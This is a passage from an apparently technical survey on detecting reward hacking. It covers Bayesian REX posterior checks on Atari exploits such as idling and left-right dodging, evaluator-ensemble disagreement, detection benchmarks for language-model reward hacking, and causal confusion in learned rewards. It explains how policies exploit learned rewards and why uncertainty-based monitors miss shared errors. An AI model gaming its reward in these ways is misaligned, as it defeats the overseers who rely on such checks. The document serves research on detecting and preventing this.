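It is unclear which reward trained the 2020 policy. Brown and colleagues' main results table gives Enduro scores of 487.7 for the mean-reward policy and 135.0 for the MAP-reward policy, but two appendix tables swap the two scores. The appendix table of Enduro predictions agrees with the main table, while the text discussing it matches the tables with the scores swapped. This doesn't affect the counts of false alarms below, because both policies beat the best demonstration in every game.

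### A hack that training found

The no-op policy is a guess at what an exploit might look like, but Brown and colleagues also tested a real one. An earlier version of Bayesian REX, trained without all the self-supervised tasks, had produced a Beam Rider policy that repeatedly presses left and then right. This keeps the ship between two of the enemies' firing lanes, where it can survive for a very long time. They compared this policy with two others over the first 2,000 steps of play.

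| Beam Rider policy | Mean return | 5% quantile return | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true score | 36.7 | 19.5 | 2,135.2 |
| Trained on the Bayesian REX reward | 68.1 | 38.1 | 649.4 |
| Left-right hack | 28.8 | 10.2 | 2.2 |

Both the mean and the quantile rank the hack last. Since the mean was enough, this test doesn't show that looking at the low end of the posterior is necessary. The quantile does separate the hack more clearly, because the hack's quantile is 52% of the true-score policy's, while its mean is 78%. But even that gap is small, given that the true-score policy scores over 2,000 points and the hack scores 2.

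Both statistics also rank the imitation policy well above the policy trained on the true score, even though the latter earned more than three times as many points. Length can't explain this, since all the recordings are 2,000 steps long. The imitation policy was trained on the same posterior over rewards that is now used to evaluate it, and training tends to find behaviour that such a posterior overvalues. The left-right hack exploited an earlier reward function and was not trained against the new posterior. A hack that was would probably have been harder to spot.

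The flag wasn't tested on a policy that exploits a Bayesian REX reward, because none was available. In all five games, the policies trained on these rewards outscored the best demonstration, which is a good result for the reward learning. Two other policies from the same experiments would have been useful tests, but the paper doesn't report their predicted returns. Both were trained on Seaquest, one with rewards from a group of five T-REX networks and the other with rewards from a network with dropout, and both scored exactly 0.

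### Turning the quantile into a rule

Brown and colleagues set no cut-off, so they have no rate of false alarms or misses. A simple rule is to flag any policy whose 5% quantile return is below checkpoint A's. Checkpoint A is a very weak player, so a policy that looks worse than A in the pessimistic case is suspect.

The counts below come from applying this rule to the published averages. Every flag counted in the third and fourth columns is a false alarm. The learned policies were trained on the mean and MAP rewards of Bayesian REX, and checkpoints B to D all have higher true scores than A.

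| Method | No-op flagged | Learned policies flagged | Checkpoints B to D flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian REX | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 15 |
| Five T-REX networks | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 15 |
| Dropout | 2 of 5 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 15 |

Bayesian REX fails to flag the no-op policy in Breakout and Seaquest, and its one false alarm is on the MAP-reward policy in Breakout. Its tables include only five learned policies, compared with ten for the other two methods. On those five, the group of networks raises four false alarms and dropout raises none.

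The group of networks flags nearly everything, but the comparison is unfair to it. Its quantile mixes luck in the game with uncertainty about the reward, because it is the 25th lowest of 500 pooled returns (100 games scored by each of five networks). If one network gives much lower returns than the rest, the quantile is the return of a poor game under that network. Dropout has the same problem, because it pools returns from 50 random versions of one network over 100 games.

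Using A as the yardstick makes things worse for the five networks. Because the researchers centred every network's predictions on A, its quantile reflects only luck, while every other policy's also includes disagreement between networks. Good policies can therefore fall below A merely because A was the reference point. (Two of the Breakout figures look odd as well. For both learned policies the quantile is above the mean, which can only happen if a few returns are enormously negative.)

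The networks' mean return avoids most of this and works better than their quantile, flagging all five no-op policies and four of the ten learned ones. It is still a crude detector. In Breakout and Seaquest it ranks checkpoint A above B, C and D, so it flags the long idle games there by giving lower scores to long games in general.

Five networks are also very few, but adding more may not be enough. On synthetic data with a known amount of noise, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) found that disagreement between networks predicted the size of the model's error only weakly, even in the best case. The correlation improved with more networks.

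To measure what the quantile adds for Bayesian REX, we can apply the same rule to the mean. Flagging any policy whose mean return is below A's would catch two no-op policies and raise no false alarms among the five learned policies. Using the quantile instead catches one more no-op policy, in Beam Rider, but raises one false alarm, in Breakout.

The numbers are far too small to give reliable rates. Even if the five games were a random sample, catching three out of five would be compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. Suppose the check did catch 60% of exploits and wrongly flag 20% of good policies. If one policy in ten were an exploit, only a quarter of the flags would be correct.

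The rule also has trouble with policies from other sources. The left-right hack has a quantile of 10.2 and checkpoint A has 7.9, so the rule misses the one exploit that training discovered. It would also flag the good human games in Beam Rider and Enduro, whose quantiles are below A's although the person outscored A in both. (The Beam Rider recording is shorter than A's average game, which partly explains its low return.)

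If policies are compared with checkpoint B instead of A, the rule also flags no-op in Breakout, which brings the total caught to four out of five, and the number of false alarms among learned policies stays the same. But nobody would know to choose B without seeing the true scores, and in real use there would be no checkpoints trained on the true reward.

The cut-off could be set at zero, which needs no checkpoints and is easy to interpret. The prior keeps the worst-ranked demonstration's return at zero or more, so a negative 5% quantile means that at least 5% of the sampled rewards place the policy below that demonstration. This cut-off flags the no-op policy only in Beam Rider and Enduro, but it still flags the Breakout MAP-reward policy.

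### Dividing by the length of the game

The three no-op exploits all work by making the game last longer, so an obvious alternative is to divide the mean return by the number of steps. This requires only a single reward function, with no measure of uncertainty. It ranks the no-op policy last in four games, but in Seaquest it ranks no-op above checkpoints A, B and D and just below C.

The next table compares four statistics computed from the published Bayesian REX averages. Checkpoint A is the cut-off except in the fourth column, which pairs each no-op policy with every checkpoint and learned policy reported for the same game and counts how often the no-op policy is lower.

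| Statistic | No-op flagged | Learned policies flagged | Pairs with no-op lower | Left-right hack | No-op in Breakout, 2019 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 13 of 25 | Missed | Missed |
| 5% quantile return | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 19 of 25 | Missed | Caught |
| Mean per step | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 22 of 25 | Missed | Missed |
| 5% quantile per step | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 24 of 25 | Caught | Missed |

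In the 2020 results, the mean per step catches one more no-op policy than the plain quantile and, unlike the quantile, raises no false alarm in Breakout. This much simpler correction also works as well as the quantile in Beam Rider, so the published evidence for the quantile as a detector is weaker than that example suggests.

Uncertainty still seems to help somewhat. Dividing the quantile by length catches no-op in Seaquest too, where no-op gets 0.0084 per step and the checkpoints get at least 0.0100. It also barely catches the left-right hack, which gets 0.0051 per step against A's 0.0058. It still raises the false alarm in Breakout.

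Adopting the last row as the best detector would be a mistake, because we would be choosing it after seeing the answers, and it fails in the 2019 version of Breakout. There the no-op policy's mean return per step is 0.063, three times checkpoint D's, so the exploit doesn't depend only on long games. The sampled rewards are higher per step for an idle screen than for any checkpoint's play, so the mean per step doesn't flag no-op. The quantile per step doesn't flag it either. No-op's quantile is very negative and A's only slightly negative, but no-op's game is so much longer that its quantile per step is higher.

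Per-step rules also make mistakes in Space Invaders. The rule that uses the mean per step misses the human player who hid behind a shelter and scored nothing, because his mean of 0.088 is above checkpoint A's 0.082. It flags the player who shot only two columns of aliens, whose mean is 0.077, even though that game scored 315 points and A averages 195. The rule that uses the quantile per step makes the same two errors.

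Dividing the return by episode length only counters exploits that work by making the episode last longer. A policy could instead find a screen where the inferred reward is too high and revisit it as often as possible. Its return per step would then be high, so the correction would not expose it. The per-step mean is still a sensible baseline that any detector based on reward uncertainty ought to beat, and cases where the two disagree are worth investigating.

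### Later tests of hacking detectors

Nobody seems to have repeated the Atari no-op test with more games or with hacks trained against the posterior. Researchers have since mostly moved to other detection methods and built much larger tests for them.

In 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built four environments with misspecified rewards and trained agents of different abilities in each. More capable agents often earned a higher stand-in reward and a lower true one. In some cases, behaviour changed abruptly at a certain level of ability, and the true reward fell sharply. They therefore proposed a benchmark task for *anomaly detection*, in which a program has to pick out the policies that behave abnormally, and supplied several baseline detectors. Any rule based on checkpoints could miss these abrupt changes, because a series of weaker policies may show no sign of what a stronger one will do.

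Anomaly detection has the same difficulty with Breakout as posterior spread does. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a traffic simulation in which the exploiting policy stops cars indefinitely on a motorway's on-ramp, which human drivers hardly ever do. To prevent such hacking, they optimise the stand-in reward with a penalty for visiting situations that are rare under a trusted base policy. The penalty makes sense when the base policy is already decent, but if the base policy came from twelve poor games of Breakout, the penalty would also discourage clearing the upper rows.

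*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) covers 15,247 episodes from 15 environments, including Atari games. It combines separate detectors for six kinds of hacking. In the paper's first version, 78.4% of the flagged episodes were real cases, and the detectors found 81.7% of all real cases, for an F1 score (which combines the two rates) of 80.0%. Established anomaly detection methods scored 10.4 to 14.7 points lower. Designing detectors for specific kinds of hacking evidently helps, but posterior spread was attractive partly because it doesn't require a list of them.

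The newest benchmarks concern language models, and their detectors are usually other language models that read a record of what the first model did. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) follows Pan and colleagues in treating detection as anomaly detection. Its test set has 517 records of programming work, of which 249 are clean. The best model tested, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score (averaged over hacked and clean records) of 45% when it judged each record alone and 63% when it saw several together. Hacks were easier to spot when the group included more clean records. This supports the general idea of judging a policy against known ones, as the checkpoint rule does.

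Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, combined eleven public datasets and tested six inexpensive models as detectors on 5,021 examples. They report a measure called AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen hack gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean example. The best model reached 0.962. (The pairs column above is the same kind of measure, though 25 pairs from five games can't support a serious comparison.)

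Two of their findings apply to any detector. First, a reasonable ordering of examples doesn't guarantee a usable cut-off. The weakest model, GPT-5 Nano, had an AUROC of 0.817, but it flagged 35.3% of clean examples at the shared cut-off because its suspicion scores were too high overall. Second, a pooled result can hide poor performance on part of the data. For the four strongest models tested on all the data, accuracy was 10.7 to 15.9 points lower on long records of tool use than on the other sources. Averaging the Atari results over five games would similarly hide the complete failure in Seaquest.

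These detectors look for cheating in a record of what the model did, so they depend on the cheating being recognisable. The Atari exploits would be recognisable, since anyone watching Breakout for a minute would notice that the ball never moves. A check based on sampled rewards would be most useful where observers can't tell good behaviour from bad, but none of these tests covers such a case.

Bou and colleagues came closest to the test that the Atari work lacks. They divided their comparisons into five rounds, updated the reward distribution after each, and trained language models on its average reward to produce less toxic text. The model trained on the first round's reward learned to avoid toxic words by repeating itself, losing the topic and breaking off abruptly, but models trained on later rounds' rewards didn't exploit them in this way. They therefore had one hacked policy and several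 sound ones, all trained on rewards from the same method, and a measure of uncertainty for each reward. Their main results don't report how often that uncertainty would have flagged the hacked policy and passed the others.

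## Following up a flag with new rankings

A person can correct both the false alarm in Breakout and the miss in Seaquest by watching the policy play and ranking one of its games against the demonstrations.

1. Record a game by the suspicious policy and watch it.
2. Decide which demonstrations it is better or worse than. A reviewer can leave out any comparison that is hard to judge.
3. Run the game through the frozen encoder, add up its features, and add the new pairs to the likelihood.
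4. Run the sampler again and recompute the mean return and 5% quantile return of every policy, including those that nobody doubted.

A single label on a long game can strongly affect the inferred reward, because gaps between total rewards grow with game length. If a sampled reward gives the new game 100 less than a demonstration that the reviewer ranked below it, the label has a probability of about e^−100 under that reward, with β at 1. A reward that gave all twelve demonstrations equal totals would assign the 66 original comparisons a joint probability of about e^−46. One mistaken label can therefore outweigh the whole original ranking, so a second person should check such labels.

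### Two labels in Breakout

Brown and colleagues added one game by the MAP-reward policy, ranked above all twelve demonstrations, and one by the no-op policy, ranked below them.

| Breakout policy | True score | Mean before | Mean after | 5% quantile before | 5% quantile after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | 0 | 41.2 | −5.0 | 1.0 | −13.5 |
| A | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B | 15.8 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
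| C | 27.7 | 10.6 | 18.3 | 5.8 | 12.1 |
| D | 41.2 | 13.9 | 26.3 | 6.2 | 17.1 |
| MAP-reward | 401.0 | 98.2 | 606.8 | −370.2 | 289.1 |

The six policies make 15 pairs. Before the new labels, the mean ordered 11 pairs correctly and the quantile ordered 9. Afterwards, both ordered all 15 correctly.

The new label on the MAP-reward policy rules out rewards that penalise the upper bricks heavily, but this explains only part of the rise in the policy's mean from 98 to 607. A reward that puts the policy 50 points ahead of the demonstrations fits the label almost as well as one that puts it 500 ahead. Perhaps ranking the no-op game last removed the rewards that give credit for idle time, and the remaining rewards give more credit for breaking bricks. Brown and colleagues added both games at once, so their results can't separate the two effects.

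Anyone repeating the experiment should also check the prior, which requires the worst-ranked demonstration to have a return of zero or more. The no-op game is now ranked worst, so if the prior were applied strictly, its return could never be negative. Its mean return is −5.0, so Brown and colleagues apparently either kept applying the condition to the game originally ranked worst or dropped it.

### One label in Seaquest

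In Seaquest, they added a single 3,000-step segment of the no-op policy's game.

| Seaquest policy | True score | Mean before | Mean after | 5% quantile before | 5% quantile after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | 0 | 2,471.6 | −321.7 | 842.5 | −578.2 |
| A | 338.6 | 24.3 | 0.5 | 10.8 | −0.5 |
| B | 827.2 | 53.6 | 3.7 | 24.1 | 2.0 |
| C | 872.2 | 56.0 | 3.8 | 25.4 | 2.1 |
| D | 887.6 | 55.8 | 3.2 | 25.3 | 1.5 |

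The segment has to be long enough that ranking it last corrects the old rewards. Those rewards gave an average of about 0.025 per step for staying alive, so 500 steps of idling would have earned about 12, half of checkpoint A's return. Ranking a segment that short last would have been consistent with a reward for survival. A 3,000-step segment earns about 74, more than any checkpoint, so ranking it last contradicts that reward.

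The sampler has to run again because keeping only the old rewards that agree with the new label would leave hardly any. At most 5% of the old rewards gave the no-op game less than 842.5, and under the new posterior it averages −321.7.

The correction also introduced a new ranking error. Checkpoint D has the highest true score, but it now ranks below B as well as C, so both statistics get two of the six checkpoint pairs wrong instead of one. This error is minor, since D's true score is only 7% higher than B's. More importantly, every checkpoint's mean return fell by more than 90%, because most of the predicted return had been reward for survival. Without that reward, little remained to distinguish one competent player from another.

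### Would the correction catch the next exploit?

The policies that changed most are the ones that Brown and colleagues had just labelled. No-op games are much alike, so once the researchers had ranked one no-op game last, the no-op policy's last place added little beyond that label. This circularity is the main objection to treating the two cases as evidence that the safeguard works.

The original rankings gave no evidence about at least 53 of the 64 directions in the space of weights, and adding two more games still leaves at least 51 directions without evidence. If another exploit's features lie mostly in those directions, the new labels do little to expose it.

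A fairer test would label one exploit and check a different one. In Beam Rider, for instance, the researchers could have ranked a no-op game and then checked whether the left-right hack's quantile fell. They don't report such a test.

Results from language models suggest that fixing known exploits often isn't enough. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models to write counselling replies and short stories, using reward models learned from human preferences. Every five training steps, a separate language model read 32 outputs and could write a penalty for a bad habit that the reward model seemed to encourage. It found 20 of these habits in the counselling task. The researchers also tried retraining the reward model on the habits they had discovered, which is similar to the re-ranking step, but training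 still led to reward hacking. Continuing to look for new habits during training worked better.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training. In each round, they collected preferences on the latest policy's answers, retrained the reward model, and trained a new policy. A larger reward model supplied the preferences in place of human judges. Exploitation of the reward model tended to shrink with each round, but the gains tapered off after three rounds and a little exploitation remained after four. Keeping the preferences from every round worked much better than using only the latest ones, which supports adding new games to the old ranking instead of starting again.

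Re-ranking also depends on a person who can recognise the exploit. That is easy in Breakout but harder in counselling. Baldo and colleagues note that psychiatrists agree poorly when rating language models' responses, even with a shared, calibrated rubric.

New rankings also depend on someone watching the policy first. The no-op policy in Seaquest had a far higher quantile than any checkpoint, so a reviewer who watched only flagged policies would have missed it. Brown and colleagues labelled it because they already knew it scored zero. A safer rule is to watch any policy whose mean return is far above the demonstrations', flagged or not. The Seaquest no-op policy's mean was 44 times the best checkpoint's. Under this rule, reviewers would also have to watch most successful policies, which is practical if there are only a few.

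### Choosing what to ask

If there are more situations to check than a person has time for, the posterior can help choose among them. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2018), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask for help where the current policy might lose the most. Their method, ActiveVaR, works on problems small enough to solve under every sampled reward. For each state s, it computes how far the current policy π falls short of the best policy under each reward, then takes a high quantile of those losses, such as the 95% quantile:

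$$s_{\text{query}} = \arg\max_s\; \text{VaR}_{0.95}\big(V^*_R(s) - V^\pi_R(s)\big)$$

The demonstrator gives the right action in that state, the sampler runs again, and the process repeats until the largest value falls below a chosen threshold.

An older method asks about the states where it is least certain which action the demonstrator would take. In one small grid, its second question was about a cell next to an unfamiliar feature. Every route from that cell crossed the feature, so the answer couldn't improve the policy. ActiveVaR asked about a feature that the policy could avoid. It also reduced the policy's loss quickly on 8×8 grids with 48 features. In another grid, where episodes could start in any state, random questions needed on average 3.45 times more demonstrations than ActiveVaR to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01.

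A second version of ActiveVaR works more like a review of a flagged policy. The robot shows eight steps of its behaviour, starting from the riskiest state, and the person marks the good and bad parts. A competing method based on information gain learned more from each question, but it took about 866 seconds per round, compared with 0.01 seconds for ActiveVaR.

Asking about the riskiest starting state doesn't always reduce expected loss the most. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two choices in a row. The options are worth +2 and −2 at the first choice and +10 and −10 at the second, and the learner doesn't know which option is better at either. With a discount factor of 0.9, the worst possible loss is 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22 starting from the first choice and 20 starting from the second,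 so ActiveVaR queries the first. If an episode is equally likely to start at either choice, a correct answer about the first lowers the expected loss from 10.5 to 9.5, whereas a correct answer about the second would lower it to 1.

Their own method places each query where the answer should reveal most about whether the policy's individual actions are seriously wrong. They compared it with ActiveVaR on 16 random instances of each of two kinds of grid. On 10×10 grids with two possible starting points, a version of their method that gives more weight to frequently visited states reached zero true loss by step 50, ahead of ActiveVaR. On 8×8 grids where episodes could start anywhere, the two methods did about equally well.

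Bajgar and colleagues also prove the first bound on the number of demonstrations needed when the demonstrator makes mistakes, but the bound is very loose. For 64 states, four actions, β = 2, a discount factor of 0.9, and a tolerance and failure probability of 0.1 each, it is about 2.4 trillion demonstrations.

None of these methods can run on Atari as they stand, because they need the best policy or its action values for every sampled reward. A ranking question could use feature counts alone. If a fraction p of the sampled rewards put a new game above a given demonstration, and the totals differ by much more than 1, the answer is expected to provide roughly this many bits of information:

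$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

If the predicted returns of the Breakout MAP-reward policy are roughly normal, about 60% of the sampled rewards put it above checkpoint D. Asking for a comparison with a game like D's would then give an expected 0.97 bits of information, close to the maximum of 1. In Seaquest, at least 95% of the sampled rewards put the no-op policy above every checkpoint, so the same kind of question would be expected to give less than 0.29 bits. But the actual answer, that the checkpoint is better, would give 4.3 bits or more. Choosing questions by uncertainty therefore misses confident errors like this one, as the flag does.

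One way to avoid the blind spot is to choose some questions without using the posterior. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) choose among versions of an environment, such as a robot task with different friction or object weights. Their method first asks for demonstrations in each version in turn, because the early reward estimate is too poor to identify the informative ones. It then chooses versions by expected information. It learned an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. For Atari, a similar first phase could rank a fixed set of simple policies, such as doing nothing, repeating one action and acting at random, which would have exposed the Seaquest problem immediately.

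Changing the environment can also reveal things that more data from one version cannot. Villin and colleagues explain that demonstrations in one version, however many, can't reveal the reward for situations the agent can't reach there.

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) learn a correction to a flawed hand-written reward. In each round, they train a policy on the current reward and ask for comparisons between its behaviour and that of a fixed reference policy. They don't need a flag, because they ask for these comparisons however uncertain the reward estimate is.

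They tested this method on four tasks known for reward hacking, including insulin dosing and traffic control. It matched or beat every alternative on all four, including methods that select the pairs with the most uncertain predictions. They simulated the preferences from the true reward, so the tests don't cover exploits that fool a human judge. The method is still probably the best template for following up the Atari check, which would mean always watching the policy that the current reward produces, whatever its quantile.

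### Deciding when there are enough demonstrations

Each new ranking takes someone's time, so the process needs a stopping rule. Trinh and colleagues use the normalised loss, where 0 is the best possible policy and 1 is no better than random. The learner stops asking when a high-confidence bound on this loss falls to a threshold ε chosen by the user:

$$\text{VaR}_{0.95}\big(\text{normalised loss of } \pi \text{ under } R\big) \le \varepsilon, \qquad R \sim P(R \mid D)$$

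They compared the rule with two simpler ones in four simulated tasks: a grid, a driving game, a lunar landing and a robot that has to reach a goal without touching lava. One of the simpler rules stops when the policy has not changed for several demonstrations. The other sets some demonstrations aside and stops when the policy agrees with all of those.

In the grid and driving tasks, the Bayesian rule was almost always right about when to stop, with F1 scores near 1. It also needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than using a held-out set. Waiting for the policy to stop changing took even fewer demonstrations but was much less accurate, since several demonstrations in a row may repeat the same information. Letting the robot choose its questions by ActiveVaR's rule reduced the number of demonstrations by about another 13%.

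Eleven people then taught the grid and driving tasks, without knowing which rule was in use, and rated the final policies from 1 to 5. The threshold ε was 0.3.

| Measure | Bayesian rule | Policy stops changing | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: states demonstrated | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Grid: rating | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Driving: states demonstrated | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Driving: rating | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

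The reduction in demonstrations was statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not. Participants made mistakes in 14% of their grid demonstrations and 8% of their driving demonstrations, so the rule worked despite some human error.

The rule would have been little help in Seaquest, even with enough computing power to apply it. Before the no-op label, a policy that idled until the emulator timed out would probably have had a low normalised loss under nearly all the sampled rewards, so the learner would have stopped requesting feedback.

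## Mistakes that all the sampled rewards share

A narrow posterior spread only means that the sampled rewards predict similar returns for a policy. They can all be wrong in the same way because they come from the same demonstrations, encoder and prior. In Seaquest, at least 95% of the sampled rewards gave points for idling, so the flag had almost no disagreement to detect.

Developers of language models have the same problem. They often score a model's answers with several *evaluators*, which may be reward models or other language models acting as judges, and treat disagreement among them as a warning. The mathematics is the same whether there are five neural networks or thousands of sampled weight vectors.

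### What disagreement measures

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write evaluator j's score for an answer as

$$r_j = q + b_j + e_j$$

Here q is the answer's true quality, b_j is a constant that evaluator j adds to every answer to the same question, and e_j is its error on this answer. The constants don't affect which answer gets the highest average score, so we can set them to zero.

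Averaging J evaluators leaves an average error ē. Each evaluator's error is then ē, which they all share, plus its own deviation e_j − ē. Disagreement is the average squared distance between the individual scores and their mean:

$$D = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}(r_j-\bar r)^2 = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}(e_j-\bar e)^2$$

The true quality cancels in the subtraction, and so does anything else that every score contains. Disagreement therefore measures only the deviations. If each evaluator's error has variance σ² and the average correlation between two evaluators' errors is ρ, then

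$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\sigma^2\Big(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\Big),\qquad \mathbb{E}[D]=\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho)$$

If five evaluators each have an error variance of σ² = 1 and their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average score has an error variance of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and their expected disagreement is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. At a correlation of 0.9, the error variance rises to 0.92 and the expected disagreement falls to 0.08, so anyone who took low disagreement as a sign of accuracy would trust the less accurate group more.

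Adding evaluators hardly helps when their errors are strongly correlated. With a thousand evaluators and a correlation of 0.9, the error variance of their average is still 0.90. High disagreement can also be harmless. Five evaluators with uncorrelated errors have an expected disagreement of 0.8, but their average has an error variance of only 0.2.

### Why the scores cannot reveal the shared error

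The two quantities above always add up to σ², so subtracting the disagreement from σ² would give the error variance of the average. But σ² measures how far the scores are from the true quality, which nobody observes.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no cleverer calculation gets round this. Take any quantity h that varies from answer to answer and averages zero over the candidate answers. Add h to the true quality and subtract it from every evaluator's error:

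$$(q+h)+(e_j-h)=q+e_j$$

The scores and the disagreement stay the same, but the average error changes by h. Two situations with different shared errors can therefore produce identical scores.

For example, suppose five evaluators give a long answer about 8 points and a short one about 6. The answers may really be worth 8 and 6, or both may be worth 7, with every evaluator overrating long answers by 1 point and underrating short ones by 1. The scores would look the same in both cases, so finding out which is true requires an outside measure of quality or an assumption about the form of the shared error.

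### How searching for high scores makes it worse

A small shared error might not matter if people used the scores only to grade ordinary answers. But developers also use them to choose answers, and the highest-scoring answer tends to be one that the evaluators overrate. Suppose a language model writes K answers and the program keeps the one with the highest average score. If v is the error variance of the average, Afrin and Shihab show that the winner's expected overstatement is at most

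$$\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

when the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. The expected loss in quality, compared with the best of the K answers, is at most twice this.

These are upper limits, but the exact values are easy to calculate in the simulation model, where true quality and errors are both normally distributed with variance 1. The winner's expected error is v/√(1+v) times the expected largest of K standard normal draws. That expected largest draw is 0.56 for K = 2 and 2.07 for K = 32. This table applies the formula to five evaluators.

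| Error correlation | Error variance of average | Expected disagreement | Overstatement, best of 2 | Overstatement, best of 32 | Winner's true quality, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 1.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 1.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 1.37 | 1.49 |

The highest-scoring of 32 answers has an expected quality of 2.07, compared with 0 for an answer chosen at random, so choosing by score still helps. But going from 2 answers to 32 makes the chosen answer's score overstate its quality by almost four times as much.

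In this model, an answer's average score is statistically independent of how much the evaluators disagree about it, so their expected disagreement about the winner is the same as for any other answer. At a correlation of 0.9, the evaluators overrate the winner by 1.37 on average, but their expected disagreement about it is still 0.08. Disagreement can point to errors only if some answers are harder to judge than others and the evaluators disagree more about those.

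Training a policy is a much harder search than picking the best of 32, and each step depends on earlier scores. The bound extends to this search only if the errors stay equally well behaved given everything already tried. Afrin and Shihab warn that this condition can fail during policy training.

### Audits of real evaluators

Afrin and Shihab then measured these quantities in real reward models. In one audit, five reward models from three model families scored answers from two small language models, up to 32 per question. A sixth reward model, from a fourth family, stood in for true quality.

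Four reward models from three families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The five simulated evaluators above would be equivalent to 1.7 at a correlation of 0.5. Using four reward models instead of one reduced the winner's overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 with one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 with the other. The loss in quality fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. The 1.5 figure is probably too low, because any noise in the sixth model's scores looks the same as an error that the other models share.

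A better audit used school mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers. A very small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and at least one answer was correct for 44 of the problems.

| Rule for choosing an answer | Problems with a correct answer chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 |
| Average of five | 12 |
| Lowest of the five scores | 13 |
| Average with a penalty for disagreement | 13 |

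The average of the five models therefore missed the correct answer in 32 of the 44 problems that had one. Penalising disagreement got one more problem right, a difference well within chance. If disagreement had been a good guide to which answers the five models overrated, the penalty should have helped more. The test is small, though, and covers one subject and one weak language model.

### What the encoder leaves out

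Bayesian REX has thousands of evaluators, but they differ only in how they weight 64 frozen features. Suppose the true reward contains a part m(s) that no weighting of those features can express:

$$R^*(s)=w^{*\top}\phi(s)+m(s)$$

For a policy π, let M_π be the expected sum of m(s) over an episode. The error in the return predicted by a sampled weight vector w is then

$$(w-w^*)^\top\Phi_\pi - M_\pi$$

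Only the first term varies across samples of w, so the second adds nothing to the posterior spread, however large it is.

In an invented shooting game, each hit earns 1 point and each wasted shot loses 1, but the encoder doesn't record wasted shots. The demonstrators rarely wasted any, so rewards of 0.9 to 1.1 points per hit fit the rankings well. A new policy fires constantly, hitting 60 targets and wasting 200 shots. Under the sampled rewards, its predicted return is between 54 and 66, but its true return is −140. A policy that plays as intended and hits 10 targets has a predicted return between 9 and 11. The mean and the 5% quantile therefore both favour the worse policy, and sampling ten times as many rewards would not change this.

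The researchers deliberately created gaps of this kind in the Atari experiments. In Seaquest, they masked the oxygen meter and the display of rescued divers, so no sampled reward could respond to either.

The Seaquest miss probably had a different cause, however. One new ranking corrected it while the encoder stayed frozen, so the features already contained enough information to distinguish idling from playing. The sampled rewards shared the mistake because the demonstrations supported a reward for survival and included nothing that contradicted it.

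A new ranking helps to show whether the features or the data caused the mistake. If the sampler can fit the new ranking and still order the old games correctly, the data were at fault. If it can fit the new ranking only by putting some old games in the wrong order, the encoder is probably missing something. In the shooting game, ranking the wasteful policy last would force the weight on hits below zero, which would put the demonstrations in the wrong order.

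### Causal confusion

A reward model can also have all the information it needs and still rely on the wrong part of it, rewarding something that correlated with success in the training data but did not cause it. Researchers call this *causal confusion*. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studies it in three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, a jointed arm has to touch a target. In the other two, a robot feeds a patient with a spoon or scratches an itch on the patient's arm.

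They made 324 recordings by adding varying amounts of random action to an expert policy, and used the known true reward to label all 52,326 pairs of recordings. They trained a neural network to learn a reward from these labels, then trained a policy on that reward. The table compares this policy with one trained on the true reward.

| Task | Test pairs ordered correctly | Learned reward: policy trained on it / on true reward | True reward: same policies | Success rate: same policies |
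|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

The learned rewards ordered unseen recordings almost perfectly, but each gave the bad policy trained on it a higher return than the good one. The Reacher arm folded up and spun very fast, because speed and reward had a slight positive correlation in the recordings. In the feeding task, nearly all the recordings brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward forward movement instead of closeness to the mouth, so the robot carried the spoon past the patient's face and behind the head.

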